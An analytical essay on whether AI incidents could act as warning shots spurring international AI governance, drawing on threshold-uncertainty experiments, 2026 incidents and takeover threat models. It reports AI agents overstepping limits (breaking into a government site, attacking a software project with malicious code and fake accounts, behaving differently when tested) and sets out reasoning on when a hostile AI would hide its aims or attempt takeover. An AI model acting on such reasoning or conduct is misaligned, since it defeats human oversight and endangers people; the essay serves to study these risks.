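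*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people know that a dangerous threshold exists but not where it is. In the game, ten players start with €31 each. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and up to ten more at €1 apiece. Every chip bought pays each player €0.05. If the group buys too few chips to reach the threshold, each player loses €15.

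In one version, the players know the line is at 150 chips. In another, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. The table shows what one player can expect to have at the end.

| What the players do | Line known to be at 150 | Line anywhere from 100 to 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All buy enough to be safe (15 or 20 chips each) | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| The others do, but this player buys only the ten cheap chips | €22.25 | €38.00 |
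| All buy only the ten cheap chips | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| Nobody buys any | €16.00 | €16.00 |

When players know where the threshold is and the others do their part, a player who skips the expensive chips saves €5 but triggers the €15 loss. Free-riding therefore loses money, so the players mainly need to coordinate.

When the line is uncertain, each chip beyond the first hundred lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer: €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would do best if everyone bought, but each does better by leaving it to the others. The players are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, and if everyone reasons this way, the group stops at 100 chips or fewer and disaster is certain.

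The results from the 400 participants largely matched this arithmetic. When the line was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, and the other two each failed because one player broke a pledge. When the line was uncertain, disaster was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four. In the version shown in the table, groups facing an uncertain line on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

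Uncertainty about the size of the damage made no such difference. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

A later experiment, reported by Barrett and Dannenberg in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range in which the line could lie. If the line is between 140 and 160 chips, each chip in that range is worth €0.80 to its buyer, still less than it costs. If the line is between 145 and 155, each chip in the range is worth €1.55, and buying it becomes rational. Behaviour changed at about this point. No group avoided disaster with the 20-chip range, while 40 per cent did with the 10-chip range and 80 per cent did when they knew exactly where the line was.

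Real warnings usually arrive after people have started acting on poor information. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reproduced this situation with a version of Milinski's game. Some groups knew the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

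| What the group knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
| --- | --- |
| Target of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid in the $132 that would have made them safe.

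Groups can cooperate despite uncertainty. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that groups coped better when players signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. Groups did worst when they did not know how likely the threshold was to be at any given point, as is usual with a new danger.

The experiments were games among students with equal stakes, and no player could gain a lasting advantage over a rival by holding back. Unlike the players, governments can also inspect and punish one another. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how incentives change than about how often governments would succeed.

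A shock seems to help most when governments learn from it roughly where the danger begins, and when avoiding that danger costs much less than the disaster would. Most disasters instead show how bad the damage can be. That may be enough for governments to agree on an ambitious shared target, but not for each of them to contribute its share.

Negotiators can also change countries' incentives without knowing where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. If a country loses more from trade restrictions by staying out than it saves by free-riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join. Governments did not need to know how much CFC the ozone layer could withstand for this to work.

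## What governments have done after AI incidents so far

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Bhopal. It has caused smaller incidents, most of them in 2026, and governments have responded with declarations, voluntary promises from companies and a planned alert channel between the United States and China. As of 5 December 2026, no binding international agreement had followed.

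### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley Declaration

The first shock was the American company OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within months a huge number of people had seen what such systems could do. The release was sudden, and officials learned of it at the same time as everyone else. But it did no obvious harm, so it only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Much of the alarm came from people who built such systems. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June Britain announced an international summit.

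The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both joined, which was easy because the declaration created no legal duties and set no limits on what anyone could build. More practically, several companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to do the testing.

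Some of this interest soon faded. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

Two binding texts on AI appeared in 2024, but governments had begun work on both before ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT came out, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, and the act became law in August 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, after more than two years of work. The treaty mainly covers human rights and democracy, and exempts national security. ChatGPT probably influenced both texts while they were already in progress, much as SARS did with the International Health Regulations.

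### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal training and evaluation exercise. The agent entered non-public areas, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government was planning tighter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

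The breach had a clear cause and did little harm, but it exposed a gap much like the one Chernobyl had exposed. A company in one country caused an accident in another, and the second country's government did not learn of it for about three months.

In July Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attacked a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were turned off, which made the attack possible but does not explain why the model chose it. The official response was an investigation, and the institute published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When its staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that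 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved.

OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during another test that summer. This incident had more political effect than the other two. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel cited it on 21 September when warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

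The PHP flaws of October differed in that no AI system misbehaved. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that criminals would use the same tools to attack before website owners could install the fixes. Several organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, in SC Media UK (October 2026), reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no widespread attacks on real websites. The main response came from programmers and website owners, not governments.

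Officials responded fastest to a discovery about cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). They named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid.

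A company or government knew about most of these incidents well before the public did, which gave it time to prepare its version of events. Birkland's focusing events leave no such time. OpenAI had about three months between learning of the Medicare breach and the public finding out. In the cryptography case the delay was sensible, because publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers, but it also meant that the public learned of the problem and the fix together. Only the PHP flaws became public before the people responsible were ready, and they caused the most visible rush to respond.

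The gravest event of the period was a deliberate attack. In August a Russian drone that seemed to be using AI chose its own target and killed three Ukrainians, an information technology professor told the Associated Press. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, raised the wider danger at the UN the following month. But the attack is a poor basis for cooperation with Russia, because the weapon did what Russia wanted. Russia also has a veto in the Security Council.

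### The companies ask for rules

On 28 July, as these incidents were becoming known, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should increase their models' abilities more slowly. Hu (2026), in the Chinese-language opinion article *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上，若真发生会多恐怖？*, explains that Amodei wanted enough time between training and release to test models and correct their behaviour, but did not want companies to stop training them. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president.

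France then convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September, where Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He and Amodei asked governments to set real safeguards and prevent any one company or country from holding all the power that AI brings.

Amodei proposed that countries agree not to let AI create biological weapons, find a method of verification, and adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control. Accounts of the verification proposal differ. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) describes it as verifying what models can do, while Hu describes it as a system through which countries check one another's promises. A laboratory can test a model it has been given, but checking another country's promises also requires finding out about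 models that country has not handed over. The ban on biological weapons looks like the easiest proposal to separate from the others, though the 1972 convention already forbids countries to develop such weapons, and it lacks inspectors.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control of AI were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had rejected international control of AI in a speech the day before. But Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that the world could not leave safety to them. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards.

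The same Council had imposed counter-terrorism duties on every country in 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, which were a far greater shock. It could in principle do the same for AI, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the United States had just said that it wanted no new structure at all. The G20 is in some ways a better place for Britain to try, because it helped to start Basel III without making any law itself. But the G20 usually works by consensus, so the American objection will matter there too, and no AI committee has experience comparable to the Basel Committee's decades of work.

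Smaller countries did what they could without the United States. Aguirre reports that on 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The declaration is a statement of principle, like the Bletchley Declaration.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026, lists six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month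 after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The closest parallel among the earlier cases is INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate, but INPO was backed by a regulator that could shut plants down. No American agency has a similar general power over AI companies, and an auditor that a company chose to hire is in a weak position to insist on changes. But the accord's deadlines are short and public, so anyone will be able to see in January whether the companies met the first one.

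Amodei asked for more in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favor the leading companies.

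Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A company that slows down alone can do little to delay those capabilities, much like a country that restrains itself while its rivals do not.

### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have come closest to a practical international measure. At the end of a summit in Washington on 26 September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in the words of ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' texts match almost word for word, except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI".

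The idea predates the summer's incidents. On 14 May, before Australia or the public knew about any of them, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese security experts had also been working on proposals in an unofficial dialogue that helps to inform the official one. They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). They proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous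 AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, they also wanted to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over serious cyberattacks.

The governments adopted the hotline but have announced no agreement on the other two, much as Washington and Moscow adopted only the communications link in 1963. Like the original hotline, the AI channel is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the modest steps on crisis communication, including a planned memorandum between the two armed forces.

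As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what kind of incident either side should report, or what should happen after a report. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The nuclear accident convention has a similar weakness, because it lets the country responsible judge whether an accident counts. With AI, a company usually holds the facts, and a government can pass on only what it has been told. Australia's experience suggests that the information can take months to reach a government, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

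Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests that the nuclear risk reduction centres set up by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987 are a better model than the hotline between leaders. The centres are staffed around the clock. Al-Sayed adds that an AI version would have to avoid their limitations.

Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

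Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump again opposed global regulation there the same day (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A new American rule took effect that day, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) quotes a consultant who thinks farm trade is much easier to settle than AI or chips and would be useful for building trust first. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

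### Who is bound, and to what

| Measure | Date | Scope | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | The EU's 27 members | Binding |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | September 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Binding, with national security exempt |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway | September 2026 | 22 countries | None |
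| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Two countries | Political commitment |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | American companies | Voluntary |
| Licences for chips serving Chinese companies remotely | November 2026 | United States | Binding |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | One company | Voluntary |

The chip rule is the only autumn 2026 measure in the table with legal force, and its purpose is to hold back a rival. None of the others stops the parties from building what they were already building.

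Warnings from companies and experts best explain the earliest steps. The Bletchley summit came after a year of such warnings but no serious accident. The warnings also explain much of the Security Council meeting, where the speakers' authority came from having built the systems they described. The employees' letter and Amodei's September essay probably helped bring about the White House Accord, though a government that opposes binding rules has its own reasons to prefer voluntary ones.

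Rivalry explains the chip rule and probably the timing of the US–China channel. In May Bessent said the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead", and in September he spoke of the need for transparency between the two leading AI powers. Zartman thinks enemies negotiate seriously when they are in a painful stalemate, which is not the situation Bessent described. A side that believes it is winning has little reason to accept limits, though it may agree to a communication channel.

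Incidents have mostly given new arguments to people who already had a proposal. But Australia's planned rules clearly follow from the Medicare breach, and the push to replace old cryptography follows from what the models found. The Hugging Face hack also gave the UN panel a vivid example.

### Is the alarm growing or wearing off?

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper Global Times, takes Amodei's warning seriously, though he is an unlikely ally of an American AI company. In his article, Hu asks whether Amodei was frightened or putting on a show, and criticises him for warning of a danger to all humanity while urging Washington to keep the best chips from China. But he argues that if Amodei is wrong, the world will have spent some extra time on safety tests, and if he is right, people may get no chance to regret ignoring him.

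Attention seems to be building. Such an argument reached Chinese readers, and in one week of September the UN's secretary-general, its scientific panel, several European leaders and the heads of rival companies all called for more control over AI. Trump signed an accord that names a deadline, even though he opposes regulation. Research on domestic policy also suggests that opportunities for policy change tend to follow several events rather than one, so a series of small incidents could help bring about an agreement that no single incident would justify.

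A less hopeful reading of the same events is that people are getting used to them. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Aguirre complained in September that new incidents were coming to light "almost daily". Almost every report ends with the news that nobody was hurt, which is true and reassuring but also gives ministers a reason to move on. Hu observes that ordinary people in China think of AI mainly as a threat to their jobs and find talk of physical danger exaggerated. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which implies that they have already failed to act on at least one.

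People may also be learning to blame AI automatically. In mid-November, several technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and American air traffic. The outages drew attention to AI, although the Associated Press reported no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them. If enough such suspicions turn out to be unfounded, people may be less likely to believe a correct one.

Responses have not become slower and weaker with each incident, as one would expect if officials had grown numb. Security agencies in two countries acted on the cryptographic weaknesses before the public had heard of them. But each response dealt with the particular problem. The agencies acted to replace the cryptography, programmers repaired the PHP flaws, and the British institute investigated the July test. The United States responded in much the same way to the false missile warning of 1979.

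Each repair was sensible, and none required another government's consent. A country can replace its own cryptography, but it cannot slow AI development abroad by itself. On that issue, the American position hardly changed between September and late November, despite the incidents that came to light in those weeks. The incidents also gave negotiators little basis for setting a limit, because they showed that agents sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, but not at what level of ability such conduct would become impossible to contain. In the threshold experiments, most groups that did not know where the threshold was failed to cooperate.

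## Would AI give a survivable warning in time?

The AI incidents of 2026 were alarming and survivable, but they did not show where the point of no return lies. A warning that did would have to meet five conditions. An alarming event must occur, people must survive it with their governments still working, they must see that AI caused it, they must draw the right lesson about the larger danger, and they must have enough time to act before the point of no return.

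If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The steps also conflict, because a minor accident is easy to survive but reveals little about losing control of AI. An AI that nearly escaped human control would reveal far more, but the next version might escape.

### Why a dangerous AI might act too soon

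AI abilities grow in stages and unevenly, so a system that could break out of a company's servers might still be bad at finding the money and computers to keep itself running. If it overestimated its chances and tried to escape but failed, engineers could study how far it got. Misuse could produce a warning even sooner, because a terrorist or a criminal can use an AI that has no aims of its own.

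An AI whose aims conflicted with its developers' might also be short of time. (Having an aim here means only that a system consistently acts to bring about some result.) *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* considers a system of roughly human ability that could best achieve its aim by destroying humanity. It would probably fail, but it might try anyway, because its developers could discard it after testing and success would be worth so much to it. *Can the AI afford to wait?* notes that more training might also change the system's aims, so it would have to weigh how fast its chances were improving against the risk of losing its aims in the meantime.

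Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over if it tries today and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year. It does better to wait if its aims have more than a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year, since 10 per cent of 50 per cent is 5 per cent. If its chance of taking over would rise only to 6 per cent, it does better to wait only if its aims have more than an 83 per cent chance of surviving. An AI therefore has more reason to wait when progress is fast, but slow progress and frequent retraining give it more reason to act early. An attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success would probably fail, so an AI that acted this early would usually give people a warning.

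Rival companies add to the time pressure, because one of their models might take over first. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* concludes that the first AI with aims and an understanding of its own situation would do best to attempt a takeover even at very poor odds. But if it expects later systems to have similar aims, it may prefer to lie low and let a stronger successor win. The essay also describes a quieter warning, in which the AI tells people to stop training new models because the next one could kill them. This warning might be true even if the AI left out its own reasons for giving it.

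Many possible aims would not justify a takeover attempt. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a model that can make a dozen paperclips now or behave well in training for a small chance of joining a takeover later. Unless the model has some use for enormous power, the second option is unlikely to be worth the trouble. A system with modest aims might take what it could get now, and if it did so openly, people would learn that its aims were wrong while it was still fairly harmless.

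### Why it might wait

A capable AI with hostile aims would have a strong reason to hide them. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in tests would prove little, because a harmless system and a hostile one biding its time would both behave well. Bostrom adds that an AI might malfunction on purpose so that its developers would shut it down, believe they had learned something, and put more trust in a successor with similar aims.

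Whether an AI gives a warning therefore depends heavily on the order in which its abilities develop. To take over, it must be able to overpower people. To avoid giving a warning, it must also be able to hide its intentions and judge whether it is ready. If it can do both before it is able to win, its first attempt is likely to succeed. If it learns to judge its readiness last, overconfident attempts should come first.

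*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares an AI that confronts its overseers with one that cooperates and collects rewards until somebody shuts it down. In the model, confrontation becomes more attractive as shutdown becomes more likely. For simplicity, the model assumes that every confrontation succeeds, which rules out the failed attempt that would serve as a warning.

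Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed in the comments about how sensibly an AI would choose when to try to take power. One expected that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational. Another replied that developers may never have selected systems for reasoning well about their own future aims, so some would act early and others would wait, whether or not that was wise. Someone else pointed out that an AI too weak to win could try to bargain instead.

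If systems do vary this much, one impatient AI that failed would be enough to reveal the danger. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence here because they show that agents can overstep clumsily while carrying out a task, but not whether a system with long-term aims would be patient.

### When a disaster teaches the wrong lesson

Even a serious AI accident may not look like one at first. If AI software controlling hospital equipment killed patients in several cities, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. Newspapers could lose interest before investigators found the common cause. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that people now get their news from separate sources chosen by algorithms, and doubts that a warning would still reach them as it once did.

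Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even if everyone accepted that AI was responsible for a disaster, they might not take it as a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could answer that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

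Bostrom described a similar mistake a decade earlier. In his scenario, engineers respond to each accident with a driverless truck or military drone by building a more capable system that has fewer accidents. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. They are right until systems can pursue harmful aims effectively, after which greater intelligence makes them more dangerous.

Engineers also need to understand an accident to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could find the fire's probable cause and change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI does something nobody asked for, its developers usually train it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

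People who doubt that AI is dangerous may be hard to persuade. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, and the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. They said that a series of incidents killing 100,000 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25 per cent. Evidence that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would raise it to 1 per cent, so they expected a harmless demonstration of these abilities to change their minds more than a large disaster would.

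MIRI's argument is strongest when governments respond only to the particular accident, as they mostly did in 2026. But a government can adopt a useful rule without having the right theory of superintelligence. Measures introduced after a disaster with a weak system, such as outside testing or a legal power to halt a training run, could also apply to much stronger systems. Prepared politicians might use even a minor disaster to win a ban, as the Iraq precedent suggests.

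### When fear does not slow a race

Governments could also draw the right lesson and continue anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The winner takes the whole prize, V, but a catastrophe would inflict the same loss, D, on each side. The chance that the AI is safe is π, and the investment needed is I.

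- The side that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The other side expects −(1 − π)D.

Each side starts to prefer going first when these two amounts are equal. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving V = I/π. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect when either side deploys.

Suppose an AI requires an investment of 10, has an even chance of being safe, and would cause each side a loss of 100 in a catastrophe. Each side will try to go first once the prize reaches 20, even though both then expect to lose 50 whichever of them does. Deployment is not worthwhile for the leader until the prize reaches 120. If a warning persuades both sides that the loss would be 200, that threshold rises to 220, but they still race once the prize reaches 20. Tan adds that a warning could even speed up the race if each side thought its own AI was safer than its rival's.

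The result depends on each side assuming that the other will deploy if it does not. If both were confident that neither would deploy, restraint would be the better choice, because each would get 0 instead of losing 50. Tan acknowledges that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the decision before a race begins, a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. The result also depends on the strong assumption that the second mover loses everything.

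Tan concludes that a warning will work only if it leads governments to change what each side gains by going first. For example, they could make a developer forfeit a large deposit for deploying an AI without an independent safety certificate, or guarantee the losing side a share of the winner's gains.

### An AI-assisted pandemic and a cyberattack

A 2026 checklist for AI warning shots has eight criteria. The event must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of asking for more AI as a remedy. A suitable policy must also be available, but that depends on preparation rather than on the event. The table applies the other seven criteria to two commonly imagined disasters.

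| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible |
| Early enough | Doubtful | Probably |
| Strong impression | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful if attacks worsen gradually |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Turns people against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |

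The pandemic would frighten people more, but it might be impossible to link to AI. Its origin might stay in dispute, as COVID-19's has, and the virus might carry no sign that an AI helped design it. The best evidence might be in an AI company's records, but the company may not have kept the conversation, especially if its filters had not flagged it as dangerous, and it might not want to reveal its role. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or use a model downloaded to a private computer.

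A severe pandemic could also exhaust governments for years while companies continued to develop AI, so the world might reach the point of no return while still dealing with the pandemic. Doctors would probably be using AI to design vaccines, which would make AI seem more like a remedy for the pandemic than its cause.

Cyberattacks on infrastructure have already happened without capable AI. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped operations, and drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. People seem to react more to disruption of their own lives than to the sophistication of an attack.

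Investigators have a better chance of finding an AI's role in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. AI agents leave traces, such as code changes made faster than any person could type, and an AI company may notice someone misusing its model. But people have expected such attacks for years, and each one makes the next less surprising. Companies can also argue that defenders need the same AI abilities as attackers, though this would be harder to argue if the defences kept failing. If a hostile government were behind the attack, the public would probably blame that government before blaming the technology.

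Some successful agreements would not have met every item on the checklist. The Montreal Protocol, for example, followed damage that had built up slowly and that scientists had not yet explained. A cyberattack could also lead to a useful rule even if it were not surprising enough to meet the checklist. Neither disaster, however, would directly demonstrate the danger that worries MIRI. Catching an AI as it secretly copied itself out of a company's computers would come much closer. But the public might see a failed escape that hurt nobody as a bug, and an AI able to attempt one might already be close to the point of no return.

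### Could concern grow without a disaster?

Some people who want limits on AI think waiting for a disaster is grim and unnecessary. Public concern has been growing for years, and grew quickly in 2026. Job losses might also persuade voters to demand limits, even if no AI escaped control.

Politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a factory accident before acting, because such disasters rarely threatened their own lives. But an uncontrolled AI could kill them and everyone they govern. If they came to believe this, they might treat the danger as they would the threat of war.

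Governments understood the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but the United States responded by building the bomb. After 1945 both superpowers said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. Believing in a danger early does not guarantee restraint, particularly when the technology also promises an advantage over a rival. Anxiety about jobs might similarly lead to retraining schemes or new taxes without restricting the most dangerous AI research.

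The Montreal Protocol and the South African negotiations of the 1990s are better precedents for acting without a disaster, though the parties to both had a fairly clear idea of what they were trying to prevent.

### A model with invented rates

A simple model can show which of the five steps matters most. Suppose warnings arrive at random at an average rate of 0.5 a year, and irreversible catastrophes at 0.1 a year. Both rates are invented. If they stay constant and the two kinds of event are independent, a warning comes first with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

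If the response takes two years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that time is e^(−0.1 × 2), or 0.82. Suppose also that governments have a 30 per cent chance of responding effectively, which covers recognising the cause, learning the right lesson and agreeing on what to do. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.83 × 0.82 × 0.30, or about 0.20. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

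| Assumption changed | Chance that the first warning leads to an effective response in time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 |
| Warnings arrive twice as often | 0.22 |
| The response takes one year | 0.23 |
| The response takes five years | 0.15 |
| Catastrophe is twice as likely each year | 0.14 |
| Governments are twice as likely to respond effectively | 0.41 |

Doubling the chance of an effective response doubles the result, but doubling the number of warnings barely helps, because a warning already comes first most of the time. The table counts only the first warning, but another may follow if governments fail to respond effectively. If each warning had the same 30 per cent chance of producing an effective response, the probability that one eventually did would be about 0.39. It would be lower if people got used to warnings, and higher if they learned from each failure.

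Strategic waiting undermines the assumption that the rates are constant and independent. Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to be clumsy, producing 0.95 warnings a year, or patient, producing 0.05. The average is still 0.5 warnings a year, and the catastrophe rate remains 0.1. A warning comes first with probability 0.90 if the systems are clumsy and 0.33 if they are patient. The overall chance that a warning comes first is therefore 0.62 instead of 0.83, and the chance of the whole sequence falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

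Under the same assumptions, three years without a warning raise the probability that the systems are patient from 50 per cent to 94 per cent. Those years should therefore make people more worried about an attack without warning, though most would find them reassuring.

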